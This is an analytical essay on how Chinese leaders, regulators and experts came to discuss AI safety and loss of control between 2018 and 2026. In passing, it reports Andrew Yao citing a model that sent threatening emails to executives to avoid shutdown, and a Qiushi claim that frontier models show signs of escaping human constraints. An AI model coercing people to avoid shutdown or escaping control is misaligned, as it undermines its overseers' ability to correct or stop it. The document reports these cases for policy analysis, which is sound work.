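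Most of the readout concerned development. The official headline, as given in Geopolitechs' *China Sets Ambitious Agenda for AI in High-Level CPC Politburo Study*, listed self-reliance first and applications second. Xi wanted China to master core technologies such as high-end chips and basic software, and to use AI in industry. One contributor to DigiChina's *Xi’s Message to the Politburo on AI* concluded that China thought it could win the competition with the United States through AI adoption, without racing toward AGI.

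Xi then said that AI was bringing "unprecedented" risks and challenges, and that China needed systems for "technology monitoring, risk early warning, and emergency response". He also asked officials to speed up work on laws, policies and ethical guidelines. Concordia AI considers this short passage one of the most specific discussions of safety mechanisms in any high-level Chinese document up to then.

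In 2018 Xi had spoken more about competition with other countries. In their 2025 article on regulating generative AI, *生成式人工智能的智慧监管*, Zhang Shuhua and Zhang Xiatian quote him describing AI as a strategic technology with a "lead goose" effect, meaning that it pulls other industries along behind it. He said faster development would help China win the initiative in global technological competition. He kept to the 2017 plan's formula on risk.

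| | October 2018 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Lecturer | Gao Wen, Peking University | Zheng Nanning, Xi'an Jiaotong University |
| Main message | AI as a strategic technology for winning global competition | Self-reliance and practical applications |
| On risk | AI should be safe, reliable and controllable | "Unprecedented" risks; monitoring, early warning and emergency response |

The priorities had hardly moved in seven years, but the language on risk had become more practical, because an emergency response system requires someone to decide what counts as an emergency and who acts. Xi did not say which emergencies he meant, and the measures would suit a large cyberattack or a wave of fraud as well as loss of control over AI. ChinaTalk noticed that his wording was closer to papers CnAISDA had circulated in Paris two months earlier than to previous policy statements, so experts may have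 supplied it.

On July 26, 2025, the organizers of the World AI Conference brought this language to an international audience in a global action plan. The English text, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), says AI brings "unprecedented opportunities for development" and also "unprecedented risks and challenges". It calls AI an international public good and proposes that countries test systems for risks, share information about threats, develop emergency responses and make misuse traceable. Each proposal has some practical value, but the plan was not binding. China also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization that month, so the plan served its older aim of gaining a larger role in making the rules.

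### Hype, waste and jobs

In August 2025 the State Council issued formal opinions that turned the AI+ slogan into policy. Science and Technology Daily's *Establishing a Multi-Party Co-Governance Pattern* (2025) described six key actions to spread AI through research, industry, public welfare and other fields, along with eight kinds of support for them. CAICT's report on AI safety governance, published in January 2026, described the program as a "development flywheel" that needed a "safety core".

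Many prominent Chinese figures were uneasy about the campaign for reasons unrelated to losing control of AI. Daniel Fu's *PRC Elites Voice AI-Skepticism* (2025) collects their statements. Mei Hong, a Peking University professor and former president of the China Computer Federation, complained that people exaggerated isolated successes without regard to context and promised too much. Sun Weimin, the CAC's chief engineer, said that large models were overhyped and still far from ready to serve as tools of production. Tan Tieniu of the Chinese Academy of Sciences worried that provinces were duplicating one another's projects and would end up with overcapacity and bad debts.

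Xi shared the last of these concerns. In July 2025 he asked a conference on cities whether every province needed to develop AI, computing power and new energy vehicles. He wanted AI to succeed and was criticizing wasteful local investment.

Fu calls skepticism about large models the consensus, but his survey evidence dates from March 2023, before most Chinese experts had used a Chinese chatbot. Not all the critics thought powerful AI was far off or impossible. Song-Chun Zhu, who called the field "exciting on the surface, but chaotic" underneath, directs a state-backed program to build AGI. He objected that large models were distracting from basic research. Still, an official who accepted Mei's or Sun's view of the technology would have had little reason to worry about losing control of it.

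Andrew Yao, by contrast, spoke of "existential risks" in June 2025 and cited a case in which a model had sent threatening emails to company executives to try to avoid being shut down.

Jobs were a more widely shared worry. The AI+ opinions called for stronger assessments of the risk to employment. Sheehan (2026), in *China is getting worried about AI & jobs*, traces the growing concern partly to an outcry over driverless taxis in Wuhan in 2024. He asked about a dozen people who inform Chinese AI policy to rank seven risks over the coming decade, in early 2024 and again in early 2026. Employment rose from sixth to second, almost level with misinformation and far ahead of the other five, which included catastrophic risk. Sheehan calls the surveys very unscientific, and a dozen people cannot represent a whole policy community. The result is still a useful check on official documents, which may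 include a paragraph on a danger that is no one's main concern.

### The framework's second version

On September 15, 2025, TC260 and China's national computer emergency center released version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework. Experts from research laboratories, universities and companies including Alibaba and Huawei contributed to it. The preface explained that AI had advanced "beyond expectation", according to *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025).

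| Subject | Version 1.0, September 2024 | Version 2.0, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons knowledge | Misuse in the biological and cyber domains | Loss of control over knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons; developers should exclude sensitive data from training |
| Loss of control | A possibility at the end of the list of risks | First among the principles in a new appendix; humans keep the final decision, with "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations |
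| Open models | No substantial discussion | Flaws may spread to systems built on them, and criminals may train "malicious models" |
| Jobs | AI would change traditional views on employment | A significant decline in demand for traditional labor |
| Legal force | None | None |

Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, present weapons misuse as one of the update's significant additions. Concordia AI had already found biological misuse in the first version, so the update mainly added detail. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology who wrote an official explainer, went further and said the update had brought existential risks, including uncontrollable AI behavior, into policy considerations.

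The countermeasures are weaker. Keeping weapons data out of training would limit a model's knowledge of weapons, but the drafters themselves warned that terrorists could use systems that look up documents while answering. A circuit breaker works only on a system that somebody still operates, and a developer cannot switch off copies of an open model on other people's computers. The drafters proposed little for open models beyond better assessment of how flaws spread. Stronger limits would have been awkward because the provinces' AI+ projects depended on free models.

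Sheehan and Singer believe the framework was written mainly for Chinese readers, which makes it better evidence of official thinking than the Action Plan. TC260 released it during China's annual cybersecurity week rather than at the United Nations a week later. The committee had also turned parts of the first version into standards. In January 2025 it published a draft list of future standards, some of which would address loss of control and the use of AI in cyberattacks. Version 2.0 introduced a system for grading risks by a model's level of intelligence, its use and the scale of that use. Ten days later, the committee invited organizations to help draft a formal standard.

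Binding rules mostly dealt with other issues. Developers registered 238 generative AI services with the government in 2024, after tests that focused on content and discrimination, and rules on labeling AI-generated material took effect in September 2025. China still had no general AI law. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argues that the CAC was in no hurry to write new binding rules and used yearly updates of the framework to keep its influence. Late in 2025, the legislature did add a clause on AI to the revised Cybersecurity Law, as Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* reports.

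Version 3.0 followed in September 2026, shortly before Xi met President Trump. That month the CAC also drew attention to loss of control and AI's biological risks, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* newsletter.

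## Leaders' signals or experts' debate: testing the explanations

By the end of 2025, Chinese officials were writing about dangers that only a few scientists had described in 2021. The order of events suggests that the scientists persuaded the officials, but three other explanations also fit parts of the record.

| Explanation | Who should speak first | What should happen next |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders' signals | Xi Jinping or the Central Committee | Experts and ministries repeat the leaders' words and drop the subject if the line changes |
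| Experts' debate | Scientists and policy advisers | Officials adopt the experts' words and, in time, their remedies |
| Foreign ideas and a seat in rule-making | Foreign scientists and governments | China creates counterparts to foreign institutions but puts few duties on its own companies |
| The policy cycle | Nobody in particular | Officials tighten control when China feels strong and loosen it when China feels weak |

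These explanations can overlap. An adviser might bring home a foreign idea, wait for a hint from the leadership and only then publish it.

### The policy cycle

The cycle is Singer and Sheehan's idea. A "Crackdown Era" followed the permissive "Go-Go Era" and lasted from early 2020 to late 2022. Chinese companies dominated the world market for facial recognition, the economy grew by 8.4 percent in 2021, and many in the Party believed that China had largely caught up with the United States, so officials felt able to be strict. They stopped the finance company Ant Group's stock market listing, fined Alibaba $2.8 billion and wrote the rules on algorithms and deepfakes.

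In Singer and Sheehan's account, the "Catch-Up Era" began with ChatGPT. Economic growth had fallen to 3.1 percent in 2022, youth unemployment reached 21.3 percent in June 2023, and the government relaxed its control to help companies. Since DeepSeek's success in early 2025, the companies have looked strong while the economy has stayed weak. Singer and Sheehan call this period the "Crossroads Era" and do not predict which way it will go.

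They write that technological confidence and economic growth had moved together until then, but the Go-Go Era fits this poorly. The economy was growing by about 6.5 percent a year, yet leaders kept regulation minimal because they thought Chinese technology was behind. Confidence in technology therefore seems to matter more than growth.

Singer and Sheehan's cycle does not explain talk of frontier risk. If it did, there should have been little such talk in 2023 and 2024. Instead, scientists signed warnings about extinction, safety research grew quickly, and the Third Plenum called for AI oversight six months before DeepSeek restored the leaders' confidence. Singer and Sheehan describe this growth themselves and connect it with senior academics and international discussion. Their cycle better explains binding rules, which cost companies money. Warnings and voluntary frameworks cost little,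 so officials could allow more of both while relaxing the rules.

### The generative AI rules of 2023

The CAC published draft rules on generative AI in April 2023. The draft would have required developers to ensure the "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of all their training data and everything their models produced, which was effectively impossible. Scholars held roundtables and published proposals for specific changes. Baidu, which had opened Ernie Bot to invited users a month before the draft, quietly lobbied for similar changes.

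Zhang Linghan, a leading scholar of AI policy, titled an analysis with the old Party saying that failing to develop is the greatest threat to security. Quoting it was a safe way to argue for looser rules. Experts who want to change a policy often borrow the leaders' own words, which makes it hard to separate leaders' signals from experts' debate.

The final rules came out in July, included many of the experts' suggestions, and called for equal emphasis on development and safety/security. The National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning ministry, signed second, after the CAC and ahead of five other bodies. In China, the order of signatures is a sign of influence. The government also delayed its plans for a general AI law.

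Developers still had a heavy burden, but the number of generative AI services registered with the CAC more than tripled between 2023 and 2024. Singer and Sheehan suggest that officials may also have come to see chatbots as less of a threat. A chatbot's forbidden answer about Tiananmen reaches one user, whereas a social media post can reach millions.

Experts therefore helped change a binding rule within three months, but they were asking for less regulation when the leadership badly wanted growth. The cycle explains the direction of the change, and the experts supplied much of the detail. Scientists who wanted limits on frontier models had no such success in these years.

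### The path of "human control"

The phrase "human control" appeared in the norms of Xue Lan's advisory committee two years before it appeared in Xi's 2023 initiative. Whether the committee influenced the initiative is harder to trace, but Xue also advised the State Council from outside government, according to Singer and colleagues, so there was a plausible route from the committee to the leadership.

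But Xi had called for "controllable" AI in 2018, before the committee published anything. Xue and his colleagues may have put Xi's term into language that scientists could use, and Xi may then have adopted their version. No public document shows who wrote the phrase into the 2023 initiative.

The meaning of human control also changed with the setting. According to MIRI's memo, Xi agreed with President Biden in November 2024 that AI should not be given control of nuclear weapons. That promise concerns what people will hand over to a machine, whereas Gao Wen's team had worried about a machine that stops following human instructions. Both are forms of human control, but a government can keep the nuclear promise without researching the scientists' problem.

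### How CnAISDA came about

Singer and colleagues reconstructed the founding of the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) from dozens of interviews as well as documents, so it shows more of how experts worked. The idea came from abroad. At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, Britain and the United States announced the first AI safety institutes, government bodies that would test advanced models for dangerous abilities. At BAAI's conference in June 2024, several Chinese panelists welcomed the idea of a Chinese institute after comments from Max Tegmark, who wrote *Life 3.0*.

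Rival groups then set up institutions in Beijing and Shanghai, and websites appeared claiming to represent China's institute. Zeng Yi announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" in June 2024 and later led an institute for the city of Beijing. In September 2024 he showed a slide naming a national network at the United Nations, but months passed without an official announcement.

CnAISDA finally appeared in February 2025, at a side event of the AI summit in Paris. It joined Tsinghua, BAAI, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, CAICT and others in a network centered on Tsinghua, so the government did not have to choose among them. Andrew Yao, whom Xi had recently praised in a public letter, brought scientific prestige, and Xue brought links to policymakers. Fu Ying was not listed on the network's website, but she presented it in Paris and wrote that it was "established with government support". Singer and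 colleagues find that claim credible, although they could not determine which ministry had provided the support.

The network, CnAISDA, had no testing role. In mid-2025 it appeared to have no budget or dedicated staff, while Britain's institute had an annual budget of £50 million and more than 100 staff. Some of CnAISDA's members tested models, but they had done so before joining. Its main function was to represent China in discussions abroad, and its website was only in English. Its English name puts "safety" before "development", the reverse of the order in Chinese.

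The English and Chinese versions of the document that CnAISDA circulated in Paris differ in a similar way. The English version proposes to "set early warning thresholds" for AI systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks, while the Chinese version proposes only early warning about such systems. A threshold is a stronger commitment because someone must decide in advance how much danger is too much. The translators may not have intended the difference, and in the first IDAIS statement the Chinese wording was stronger.

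Leaders' signals do not explain how this started, because the BAAI panel and Zeng's announcement came a month before the Third Plenum. The plenum probably helped afterward by suggesting that the subject had official approval. Singer and colleagues believe the founders were sincerely worried about catastrophic risks, but the government backed them mainly because it wanted to take part in global discussions. The experts gained a platform at home by helping the state join those discussions, which also explains why the network had so little to do inside China.

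### The critics' case

Some critics doubt that Chinese officials mean the same thing by AI safety as foreign scientists do. In 2025 Alex Colville of the China Media Project argued that Western researchers, including Sheehan and Singer, were seeing a largely imaginary convergence. His main evidence was a set of standards the CAC released that March. They require developers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, update it every month and check their models for 31 main risks, with violations of "core socialist values" listed first.

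A body involved in drafting the standards helped write one set of sample questions, which treats advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power. Colville also asked three Chinese chatbots to recommend exchange programs for preserving Uyghur culture. The models from Zhipu and DeepSeek praised government policy and named no programs, while Alibaba's named some but also promoted government initiatives.

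Ten of the 17 companies that signed the December 2024 safety commitments had contributed to these standards. Colville concluded that their pledge probably reflected the same idea of safety, which "puts political security first". He added that a state's use of AI to shape public opinion can itself count as a catastrophic risk.

Several writers made related arguments in September 2026. Puel's *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA* (2026) described China's AI race as inseparable from the need to preserve the Party's control. The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) held that Beijing was more immediately afraid of people using AI to tear society apart than of rogue machines. That month the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an essay on six main risks from AI, including the risk to the security of the political regime (Rao, *Beijing issues AI warnings but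 rejects US calls to slow development*, 2026).

Another report from that month, The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026), said Beijing could respond to a rogue AI by switching it off, shutting down the internet and detaining the people responsible. A government with that much power over its citizens may worry less about losing control of machines. Any such confidence could be misplaced, since arresting a model's developers would not stop copies running in another country.

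The critics are right about enforcement. The rules a company must meet to launch a chatbot mostly concern content, while companies could legally ignore the frontier-risk guidance of 2024 and 2025. But a government that censors chatbots can also worry about losing control of them, and three chatbots' answers to one question cannot rule out that worry. The Carnegie researchers' best counterexample is the plenum clause, which the Party placed among threats to public safety, separate from its section on content. TC260 also worked on both content and loss of control.

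The Carnegie evidence is also biased. Singer organizes unofficial dialogues between American and Chinese AI experts, so he is likely to meet the Chinese experts who care most about shared risks. He and his colleagues do, however, call the group behind CnAISDA a minority in Chinese policy.

### The slowdown dispute of 2026

Statements from American AI companies in 2026 provided an unplanned test of the explanations. In June and July, Sam Altman, executives at Anthropic and more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies said that safety might require slower development. Sheehan and Zhuang (2026) report in *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* that some mainstream Chinese media covered these statements but that the government did not respond to them.

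On September 12 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay with a plan for slowing AI development. He wanted to keep the American lead over China during the slowdown, so he asked Washington to tighten chip controls and to stop Chinese companies from training models on the output of American ones. Stan (2026) reported in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that Amodei also wanted to block China's remote access to data centers abroad.

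This time Beijing answered within days. Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the American discussion "fear-mongering" that would "only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance" (*Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*, 2026). The *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War script". It also quoted Chinese experts who thought both sides of the American debate wanted to contain China (Qi, *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, 2026).

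The difference between the summer and September suggests that officials were reacting more to what Amodei wrote about China than to the idea of slowing down. Sheehan and Zhuang interpret the state media's editorials the same way. The comparison is imperfect because Amodei's essay was more prominent than the earlier statements and Xi was about to visit Washington. President Trump had also rejected new limits on AI, so China was not alone in refusing to slow down.

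Sheehan and Zhuang found skepticism, but not outright rejection, among Chinese experts and in the technology industry. Many doubted Amodei's motives, and others questioned whether a slowdown was feasible. In conversation, some influential members of the policy community said they were increasingly concerned about frontier risks and interested in slowing development as one response. If experts only repeated their leaders, they would not have said this after the Foreign Ministry had spoken. But they said it privately, while the experts in the state media supported the official line.

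China's wish to help make the rules explains the official side of the dispute well. Lim (2026), in *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms*, argues that Beijing wants to help set AI standards as an equal. When Xi met Trump in late September, they agreed on a dialogue about superintelligence and a channel for incidents. Xi said that AI must stay under human control, but neither government agreed to slow anything down, according to Channing Lee in SCSP (2026), *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*. China had just dismissed a plan under which it would have been the country held back, but it was willing to talk as one of two powers.

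Chan (2026), in *How China became climate-pilled*, concludes more generally that Chinese policymakers have to see AI safety as a domestic priority, not a foreign demand. He compares AI safety to climate policy. China has plenty of coal, so energy security alone would not have made it work so hard to move away from coal. Chan takes the effort as a sign of real belief. By the end of 2025, China had made no comparable sacrifice for frontier AI safety.

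### *Qiushi* and the survival of humanity

On November 16, 2026, the Party's theoretical journal, *Qiushi*, published a much stronger warning. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (on the practical challenges of governing AI globally), Qing Yuan (2026) wrote that frontier models were already showing signs of escaping human constraints. Qing Yuan added that during an "intelligence explosion", AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect, and that risks to human survival could even appear. Gao Wen's team had made much the same argument in an engineering journal five years earlier.

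Sheehan considers it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet, according to *Trump on superintelligence*, a post by jacquesthibs (2026) on the forum LessWrong. The post adds that some readers may take it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy.

A signal from the top came first, when Xi spoke at the World AI Conference in July. Qing Yuan cited the speech as guidance. *让人工智能不断增进全人类福祉、推动人类文明进步* (2026), a commentary on the speech by the state news agency Xinhua, called for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI "safe and controllable". Qing Yuan repeated most of that sentence but ended it with AI remaining "always under human control". The commentary mentioned neither an intelligence explosion nor a threat to human survival. Xi's speech seems to have given the journal permission to discuss the danger, but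 the journal's description of it came from ideas scientists had been discussing for years.

Qing Yuan's proposed remedies were much milder than the warning and did not include slowing AI development. Qing Yuan wanted countries to share safety technology and to begin cooperating on less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. Qing Yuan also criticized export controls and promoted the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had recently launched in Shanghai.

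The article appeared three days before Xi met Trump again, in Shenzhen, so the editors may have had the talks in mind. But the talks cannot be the whole reason, because *Qiushi*'s website republished the section on challenges after they ended, on November 27, as *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026). This version kept the warning about human survival but left out the remedies, apart from a link to the full article.

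### What silence can show

The amount of open disagreement depends on the subject. Lawfare contrasts the United States, where courts, companies, journalists and community groups argue over AI policy, with a Chinese state that suppresses dissent. Still, Chinese scholars openly criticized the draft rules of 2023, and Fu found many prominent skeptics of the AI boom in 2025. Both groups were arguing about how to develop AI, not whether to.

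A slowdown would challenge that aim, and the experts who were interested in one did not say so publicly. Their silence is weak evidence of what they believe. The public record may also overstate the leaders' influence, because it includes the views of experts who agreed with them and leaves out those of many who had doubts.

Company leaders say little about policy but are more open about their technical plans. According to jacquesthibs, Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist has called AI that improves itself "a very plain idea". In 2024, Zhipu's chief executive signed the IDAIS red line against systems that improve themselves without explicit human approval and help. Zhipu could still respect that line if people approved each round of training, but it is now working toward the ability its chief executive agreed to restrict.
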